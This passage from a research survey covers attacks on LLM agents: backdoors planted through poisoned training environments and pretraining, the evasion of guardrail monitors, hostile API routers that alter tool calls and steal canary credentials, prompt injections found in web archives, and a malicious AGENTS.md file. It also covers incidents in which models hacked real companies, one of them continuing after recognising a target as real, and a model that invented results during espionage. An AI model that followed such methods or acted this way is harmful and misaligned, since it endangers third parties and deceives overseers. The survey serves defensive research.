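An attacker who poisons the data directly needs few samples and can use a trigger that looks harmless, such as a privacy notice in a customer's record. On the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. On the web tasks, leaks first appeared at 225 samples, and 454 samples, or 1% of the data, raised the leak rate to 99.1%. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the leak rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7%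 for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Attackers can also plant harmful actions other than leaks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BadAgent, in which a trigger on a web page made a shopping agent buy the attacker's product. However, BadAgent's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which few attackers could arrange. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) finds that an attacker may not need the agent's training environment, because a small amount of ordinary prose in the text used for a model's initial training can plant a harmful action that survives later, benign training as an agent.

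### Safeguards that missed the poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on the traces from the poisoned environments. On the web data, AprielGuard detected 69.3% of poisoned samples without flagging any clean ones, while none of the other three detected more than 7%. On the customer-service data, the highest detection rate was 20.8%, from a model that also flagged half of the clean samples because they contained addresses and card details.

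About 158 samples would remain in the customer-service data, which is probably enough, since 100 sufficed in the direct-poisoning experiment. The web case is less certain, with about 380 samples remaining. The researchers treat this as enough because it is well above the 225 needed to produce any leaks, but it is below the 454 that worked almost every time, so AprielGuard might still have weakened the attack.

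The researchers also used two guardrails to monitor the trained agents as they worked. One was LlamaFirewall, and the other was one of the four that had screened the data. Neither made a difference on the customer-service tasks, and the better one reduced the web agent's leak rate only from 91.7% to 84.6%. Boisvert and colleagues argue that these tools fail because they judge inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another server can be a normal part of the job, so a monitor has to check the action against the user's request.

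For backdoored base models, the researchers tried a method that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed the weights. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to differences between the data used to define normal behaviour and the test tasks.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

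*Malice in Agentland* found that fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean samples, the customer-service models still leaked data more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. The web models still did so every time, even after training on a clean version of the poisoned data. But these models had been trained on data sets that were a quarter or half poisoned, so their backdoors may have been unusually strong.

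*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for coding agents. The backdoor made an agent upload a file of credentials when it saw a particular comment in the code. The developer trained the backdoored model first on 5,000 clean traces, then with reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks. The researchers also tested a second version of each model, which the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

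| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The ordinary backdoors worked every time before the developer's training. Clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two cases.

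The largest of these models solved 33.7% of standard coding tasks before the attacker inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that might have given a careful developer another reason to reject it.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 customer-service tasks that never contained the trigger. Task success rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the attack success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. A simple explanation is that if the trigger never appears during training, the agent never performs the harmful action, so the reward can't discourage it. Even if the trigger did appear, a reward that depends only on finishing the task wouldn't penalise an agent that leaked data and then finished.

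These tests measure whether an existing backdoor survives a short period of honest training, so they don't settle what happens in large-scale reinforcement learning. A hostile environment might be able to plant a backdoor in a language-model agent through rewards, and far longer training on varied tasks might remove one. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the first possibility. It describes planting a backdoor during reinforcement learning by adding about 200 poisoned prompts to the training data, without changing the reward checker. However, that backdoor makes a chatbot give harmful answers and doesn't involve an agent's actions.

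### Buying environments, and checking them

AI developers now buy many training environments, which makes it more important to know whether outsiders can plant backdoors through them. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement learning environments as central to how the leading companies train models. They cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over a year. According to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, companies have outsourced much of the work of building copies of websites for agents to practise on. Developers can also share environments through a public hub run by Prime Intellect, whose researchers discuss it in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

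Little public evidence exists on how buyers check the environments they receive. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that buyers choose vendors based more on their effect on research than on formal procurement. This is an investor's impression of the market and does not specifically cover security checks.

The most detailed account of vetting is in *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 147 environments and audited the environments throughout. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions for reference answers in the feedback, suspicious clusters of identical scores and agents reading the grader's files. They also reconstructed what the agent actually did in the three best sessions in each environment.

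A total of 305 fixes were made across 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, the agent received some form of the correct answer, often in an error message or other feedback. In one public set of coding tasks, about a fifth of the tasks still contained the solution in another branch of the project's repository.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that AI models told to look for ways to cheat found them in 409 of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing reward checkers before training by giving them many varied answers and looking for wrong ones they accept.

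These audits concern accidental flaws and cheating by the agent, not attacks by the environment's author. Zarov and colleagues trust the environment server, which holds the reference answers, and distrust everything the agent can change. If the vendor is the attacker, that server may itself be hostile. Their audit would also find little evidence of a backdoor like the one in Daze, which neither reveals answers nor produces unusually high scores. The audits do show that serious flaws can remain in widely used environments for some time, so a deliberate flaw might pass for a mistake.

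Daze executes actions that the agent didn't choose, so a developer could try to detect it by logging the agent's chosen actions, replaying them in another physics simulator, and looking for states that those actions couldn't have produced. Ordinary differences between simulators might hide some of these states. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can inspect, but add that inspection can miss the attack because it can resemble the random variation that developers add to make robots more robust.

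The developer can run neither check on a simulated shop that runs only on the vendor's servers and has no second version. The developer can still test the trained agent elsewhere, but the test will miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

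## Measurements of live relays, websites and planted files

A backdoor that waits for its trigger can pass every test a developer runs before release, and a hostile relay can hide from its customers in the same way. To look for hostile relays, researchers have opened accounts with hundreds of relay services and planted bait in the traffic. Others have searched web archives for planted instructions. These studies show a good deal about what attackers try in practice, but much less about how often they succeed.

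### Why a router reads everything

An API router, the trade name for a relay between an agent and a model, gives the customer one address and one key for many models. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router checks the customer's key, chooses one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the reply back and records the usage for billing.

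Developers use routers to switch between models, save money, fall back on a second provider when the first fails, and use models in countries where direct access is restricted. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, report that OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

A router can read the messages it relays, even though they are encrypted in transit. TLS, the usual web encryption, protects data between the two ends of a connection, and a router uses two connections, one with the customer and one with the provider. It decrypts whatever arrives on one and encrypts it again for the other. In between, it holds the user's prompts, files, passwords and tool results in plain text, along with the model's replies. The router doesn't have to break into anything, because the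 customer entered its address in the agent's settings.

Suppose a coding agent asks the model how to install some software, and the model returns a command that downloads the installer from the software's official site. A hostile router replaces the site's address with the attacker's. The tool call is still in the right format, so the harness runs it. A subtler attack misspells a package name instead, so that the command fetches the attacker's lookalike package from the same trusted directory.

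As with the swapped delivery address in the pump purchase, the model read untampered text and gave the right answer, so neither filtering its input nor training it to ignore planted instructions helps. A defence has to check the tool call after it reaches the harness and before it runs, but the harness has no copy of the original reply to compare it with.

### Bait for 428 routers

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify storefronts, and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley's blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) quotes the study at length and describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent. The agent's tasks involved running commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed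 every tool call the router returned and monitored network connections, file changes and new processes. Another agent then reviewed the suspicious runs.

The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
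| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to the use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a tester who sent only ten would have missed it. The other injected code only when the agent was running autonomously, with no user approving its tool calls, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. A tester who worked only in Python would not have caught it, however many requests they sent. Liu and colleagues caught both, but acknowledge that routers may have had other triggers that their tests did not set off.

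To detect theft, the researchers used canaries, which are credentials that exist only to reveal when someone uses them. They sent keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the routers as part of the agent's traffic. If AWS later recorded activity under one of these keys, somebody had copied it along the way. This happened with 17 free routers. The researchers also exposed the private key to a wallet containing the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and one router drained it, taking less than $50.

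A canary shows that somebody used a credential but doesn't always identify who. Routers often buy access from other routers. In one example from the study, a Taobao reseller buys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. Any party in such a chain can read the traffic, and the customer chose only the first. Canaries also can't detect anyone who copies a key and never uses it, or who keeps only the customer's source code. The true number of routers that leaked credentials could therefore be well above 17.

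The 2.1% rate (nine of 428) applies only to the routers sampled. These were low-priced services, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. The sample did not include enterprise or invitation-only services, which may be safer. Even for the market sampled, the rate could be too low, because testing could miss routers that turn malicious only when a hidden trigger is met. The rate also counts routers rather than customers, so it doesn't show how many people used the hostile ones.

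The study also can't show whether paid routers are safer. Even if its samples had been random, one hostile router among 28 would be consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, and eight among 400 with a rate from about 1% to 4% (95% confidence intervals).

### How traffic reaches strangers

An honest router can expose its customers if it buys access from someone careless or dishonest. Liu and colleagues examined this in two further experiments. They call these poisoning studies, although neither involves training data.

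In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. It wasn't always possible to tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had used the key.

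In the second, the researchers set up decoy relays with known security flaws or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people then built them into working relay services. About 2 billion tokens passed through them. The traffic contained 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The agent could run commands in every session, and 401 sessions (91%) were running autonomously.

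The researchers could have altered commands in any of these sessions, and in the 401 autonomous ones, the harness would have run them without human approval. The second router with a trigger was set to act in autonomous sessions like these. Most users presumably didn't know about the decoys, since an agent's settings contain only the first router's address.

However, one careless user could account for many of the 440 sessions. People who use cheap resold access may also be more willing than others to let an agent run unsupervised, so 91% can't be taken as the rate for Codex users in general. The decoys measured only exposure, and the study doesn't report that anyone attacked these sessions.

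A company that hosts its own router avoids resellers but still has to trust the router's software. In March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, on PyPI, the public directory of Python packages. According to Fu and colleagues, these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that the malicious code could access every request and response on affected systems.

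Accounts differ on how the attackers did it. Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one, while Crosley cites reporting that the attackers stole a PyPI publishing token. Crosley also describes a LiteLLM flaw, disclosed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The disclosure does not establish that anyone exploited the flaw.

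### Whether the altered command runs

Liu and colleagues built a hostile router and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and altered package names did so 99.6% of the time. None of the four programs checked whether the router had changed the reply. These figures measure only delivery, and a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have prevented harm.

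Fu and colleagues recorded coding agents working on three real software bugs, then replayed the model's recorded replies with one harmful tool call inserted at a random step. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised packages. Testing every call on all three bugs took 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method.

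The four methods of insertion were increasingly subtle:

1. Replace the model's whole reply with the harmful call.
2. Keep the genuine reply and add the harmful call to it.
3. Add the call and rewrite the model's explanation to match.
4. Generate the entire reply again, so that no boundary separates genuine text from altered text.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the harmful calls with any method. These runs used settings that approve every action automatically, but the agents also blocked nothing in tests of ten configurations across all four, including more restrictive ones.

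Two of the failures have simple explanations. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but in this test the restriction was only an instruction to the model, so the harness still executed a call that the model hadn't written. Some configurations ask a model to review risky actions, but the review request went through the same router, which could tamper with the verdict. Reviewers that the researchers reached by a separate route blocked some of the calls.

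A user might not notice anything wrong. In a comparison of four models behind Claude Code, the share of bugs fixed fell by less than one percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with the Kimi and Qwen models.

The experiment excluded settings in which a person approves each action, so the result doesn't apply to a user who reads every command. It also covered only three tasks and ran each combination of task and harmful call once. More tasks would probably not change the main result, which depends less on the tasks than on the lack of any check on where a tool call came from. The framework replays recorded replies for every step except the altered one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live model would later notice the strange command in its history and warn the user, though the command would already have run by then.

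### Instructions planted on web pages

Anyone who can write on a web page can plant instructions for agents, and researchers can search for these without opening an account or setting bait. For *AI threats in the wild*, Brunner, Liu and Pande (2026), researchers at Google, searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. They looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection.

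The real injections included invisible text with instructions for agents to change their tone, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some sites tried to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks.

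Google's researchers repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. They don't report the counts, which could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000, so the increase suggests growing interest but doesn't show how large the danger is.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection can have more than one aim, so the counts by aim below add up to more than the total.

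| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the agent's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the agent's system prompt | 13 |

Many of these are defences against companies that copy websites' content. Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to obtain secrets, although the disruptive group also includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes files.

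Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the archive. People who posted content such as job advertisements wrote 17.6%, and users who left text such as comments wrote 1.8%. This differs from the usual picture of indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text on an honest website. The operators already controlled the whole site, but the scan could detect only the lines of text they had added.

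To measure the effect of these texts, the researchers tested 100 of them on 13 models, presenting each text in four page formats and asking the model to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. It was 0.2% when models received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the response was too long for the model. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done next.

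Khodayari and colleagues also found that 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task. The figure is high partly because they searched for phrases that do this. Their search would have missed a page that only lied about a price.

Security companies look specifically for malicious cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections that Forcepoint found. One was an instruction to send a secret key, another was an instruction to delete files, and a third contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others were much milder, such as a notice forbidding the agent to answer questions about the page.

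According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same wording on several domains, though, and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they identified. But site owners also copy tricks from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of organisation.

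### Websites built to deceive agents

The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that used more than a line of hidden text. In the first, which SC Media describes, the attacker built a website disguised as documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. Hidden text on the site contained instructions for agents to buy a licence for a few dollars in Ethereum, along with code to make the payment and then produce a fake key, which would have looked to the agent like proof of purchase. This is closer to environment control than anything in the web scans, because the attacker supplied the false problem, the means of payment and the false result.

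Zscaler tested the site on an agent with browsing and payment tools, running it with 26 models. Four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. The agent was instructed to help developers with coding problems and could choose which tools to use. An agent that had to ask before spending money might have paid less often. People don't use the 26 models equally, so the share that paid (15%) is not the chance that an agent in use would pay.

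The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so they aren't evidence that the trick worked on anyone's agent. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was tricked, because the site also tried to charge human visitors. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites, which suggests a sustained effort.

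The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank, but that no model was fooled when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

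This result supports the theoretical point that an independent channel can expose a false environment. But Zscaler had done the hardest part by finding the genuine site and giving it to the model. An agent searching alone would have to suspect a problem, then choose the right site from results the attacker had tried to manipulate.

### An instruction file in a downloads folder

Coding agents often look in their working folder for a file called AGENTS.md and follow it as standing instructions. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the security vendor Forever Security claimed to have found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let whoever holds them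 act as the logged-in user.

Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It couldn't determine how the file had arrived, but assumed that a compromised website had made the browser save it, since browsers can download some types of file without the user's confirmation. The company reports that it reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. These claims come from a company that sells security services, and one file on one machine can't show how common such attacks are.

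The mechanism is still plausible. Developers use AGENTS.md to give agents legitimate instructions, so an agent has good reason to obey the file, whereas it should be suspicious of a command on a web page. The attack probably also requires the user to start the agent in the downloads folder, which the company advises against.

An attacker could also use a single planted file to gain control of the agent loop. If an instruction in the file led an agent to change the model address in its settings to the attacker's relay, all later requests would go there, even after the file was deleted. Forever Security advises users to check their agent's settings for a model address they didn't enter themselves.

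### What the attackers achieved

| Evidence | What the attackers attempted | What worked | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, router tests | Altered commands; use of copied credentials | 9 routers altered commands; 17 led to use of a cloud key; 1 drained a wallet | Under $50, from the researchers' own wallet |
| Google, web scan | Mostly pranks, promotion and deterrence; a few attempts at theft or destruction | Not tested | None reported |
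| Khodayari and colleagues | Mostly disruption and content protection | Models complied in 81 of 5,200 summary tests | None reported |
| Forcepoint, ten injections | Payment fraud, key theft, deletion, suppression of answers | Not reported | None reported |
| Zscaler, two campaigns | Small payments; endorsement of a fake site | 4 of 26 models paid; 2 accepted the fake site when they had no reference | No payment that matched the request |
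| Forever Security, one file | Malware and theft of session tokens | The vendor reproduced it on two agents | The vendor says it prevented serious damage |

The router study is much smaller than the web scans, but it gives stronger evidence of real attacks. Nine routers changed commands that an agent was about to run, and people used credentials they had no right to. Most of the text the scans found was not meant to harm an agent's user, and models usually ignored it.

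Attacks on agents may still be rare, or victims may not recognise them, which could explain why the last column shows so little confirmed harm. Someone whose cloud key leaks through a router might first notice an unexpected bill, with nothing to connect it to the router. The researchers could make that connection because each canary had no other use, whereas an ordinary customer's key may be stored in several programs and on several computers.

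### Pages that only agents see

The largest gap in the web scans is cloaking, where a site shows agents different content. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on pages that only agents can see, explains how a server can check a visitor's network address against those of security companies and data centres, and show a harmless page if it matches. A server can also give a different page to visitors that don't run the page's code, such as some crawlers. Either method could leave a clean copy in a public archive while real agents received the attack. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their scan would miss sites that target agents in this way.

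Websites have legitimate reasons to identify agents, such as blocking unwanted bots, but a hostile site could also use the methods researchers are developing for this. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) provides a public framework for fingerprinting web agents, or recognising them from the technical traces they leave. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes earlier attempts to detect ChatGPT Agent, Claude and others from their browser characteristics and behaviour.

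There appears to be no published count of sites that do this, and one would be hard to produce. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages from their scan in January 2026, 1,583 injections had disappeared. The sites might have removed the text or hidden it from the researchers' automated browser, so the team had to check by hand with an ordinary browser.

To measure directly whether sites show agents different pages, researchers could visit each site twice, once as a person and once with a real agent, and compare the pages. Many differences would be innocent, because advertisements, stock levels and prices change between visits even on honest sites. The agent would need to behave like a customer, since a hostile shop could show accurate pages until checkout. That takes far longer than reading an archived page, so the study could probably cover thousands of sites but not billions.

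### Tool and skill directories

Agents also get tools and skills (packages of instructions and code for particular tasks) from public directories. The scans of web pages would not reveal a malicious tool, because its harmful code may run only after installation. *MalTool* doesn't measure how common malicious tools are either, because its researchers added the harmful code themselves.

The evidence comes from individual cases in general software directories. The malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI. The file that Forever Security found contained instructions for the agent to install the package function-color from npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The company says the malware was two years old and had gone unnoticed until then. These cases show that malicious packages can get into the directories agents use, but they don't measure what share of agent tools is malicious.

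Researchers could adapt the router experiment by installing each tool in a sandbox with planted credentials, running it many times and checking whether anyone used the credentials. Triggers would pose the same difficulty, since the malicious search tool that Yan and colleagues describe would pass unless the test happened to try its harmful combination of settings.

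## Case reports from attacker-run harnesses and misconfigured test environments

Scans of websites and relays found many attempted attacks and little confirmed harm. Confirmed break-ins by agents appear mainly in incident reports, most of which AI companies wrote about their own models. In one case, spies ran Anthropic's Claude inside their own software and lied to it about the work. In several others, models attacked real companies after their developers told them everything was simulated. Incident reports can establish that something happened but not how often, and outsiders usually can't check the details.

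### An espionage campaign that used someone else's model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that relied on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

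The operators built a framework around Claude Code. They chose the targets, wrote the prompts and supplied the tools. The framework kept the campaign's record and controlled when it moved from one phase to the next. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing.

The operators controlled the agent loop because they ran the harness, even though Anthropic had written part of it. But nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that they forged the results of Claude's actions. The networks Claude probed were real, and so presumably were their replies. The operators lied about who had authorised the work. Claude couldn't have checked this by examining the networks more closely, because a company's servers respond the same way to a hired tester and a spy. As the provider, Anthropic could see the pattern of requests, and the sustained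 activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen credentials and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

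When the report appeared, some outside security researchers doubted that the model had worked so independently. They also criticised the report for omitting technical indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic based it on the volume, speed and pattern of activity but did not define a unit of tactical work. If the unit is a request, almost any automated attack would score highly, even one in which a few human decisions determined the outcome.

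Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report includes no transcripts, so readers can't tell whether Claude ever doubted the operators' story.

### Anthropic's test runs

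The accidents of 2026 happened in tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that builds simulated networks in which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. These tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An error left some of Irregular's test machines connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) is the most detailed account. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular ran the environment, but Anthropic's prompt wrongly described it as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. It blames a misunderstanding between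 the two companies, neither of which knew that the environment was connected to the internet.

| Model | How it reached a real organisation | Evidence that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | In every run, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real | Continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data |
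| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious package on PyPI under a name that it had found in a fictional company's instructions | It had to register with outside services, and its reasoning considered that the internet might be real | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Unreleased research model, one run | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | The machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

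In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the instructions in this scenario included the target's internal addresses. A website at an outside address was therefore not the target the model had been looking for. However, the model had struggled to reach the simulated target, and the instructions to look at internal addresses didn't clearly forbid looking elsewhere.

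The Mythos 5 run shows how a model can mistake evidence of a real environment for evidence of a simulated one. Early on, it wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. But the certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

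The correct date probably looked staged to the model because a model's background knowledge mostly ends with its training data. Knowing roughly what pumps cost gave the agent in the earlier example some protection against a dishonest shop, but here outdated knowledge led the model to reject true observations.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter more of the company's systems. Claude believed the automated scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

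Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious as these four. The same partner built all four evaluations, and in each one the model was falsely told that it had no internet access.

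### The other developers' accounts

OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar accident on August 4. Its models had also been told they had no internet access, and one attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI says this was separate from the better-known case in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

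Meta confirmed its own case the next day. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had given one of Meta's models unintended internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a security weakness at another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. The news site ComplexDiscovery noted in August that Meta had not confirmed those changes or released a full incident report.

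It is therefore unclear what Meta told its model and whether the model noticed that the target was real. Irregular attributes its customers' cases to the same underlying issue, so Meta's model may have received a similar description. This is only an inference, because the false statement in Anthropic's tests came from Anthropic's prompt, and Meta could have worded its prompt differently.

Google confirmed its case in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives Google's account of the tests, which Irregular ran in May. In one test, Gemini had to obtain information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In two others, it found credentials in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

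Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped." According to Google, it stopped after gaining access, once it had identified the companies as real. Adkins did not explain how Gemini identified them as real, or whether its instructions had ruled out internet access. Google informed the three companies but made no public announcement because, it said, the model had done no damage.

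### What Irregular has explained

Irregular says its engineers checked the fictional company's name but failed to notice the real domain. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Because the tests consist of simulated attacks, an attack on a real company was hard to spot in the logs.

Irregular's public account has been incomplete. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on August 7 the company declined to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. It had already notified Google, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. In a later post, Irregular described the disclosures as one underlying issue and gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist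 quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents.

On November 3, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and denied that the models had overcome them.

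Developers had to rely on Irregular much as their models did. Anthropic itself believed the description it passed on to Claude. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that buyers of such tests depend on infrastructure they often don't control. Anthropic could at least have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic lists the lack of careful checks among the causes.

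### Did the models lack evidence or ignore it?

These accidents had no attacker. The websites were real, so their responses to the models' actions (T) and the observations they returned (Ω) were both genuine. Only the description in the prompt was false. The accidents are relevant to hostile environments because the models acted on a description that they did not, or could not, check.

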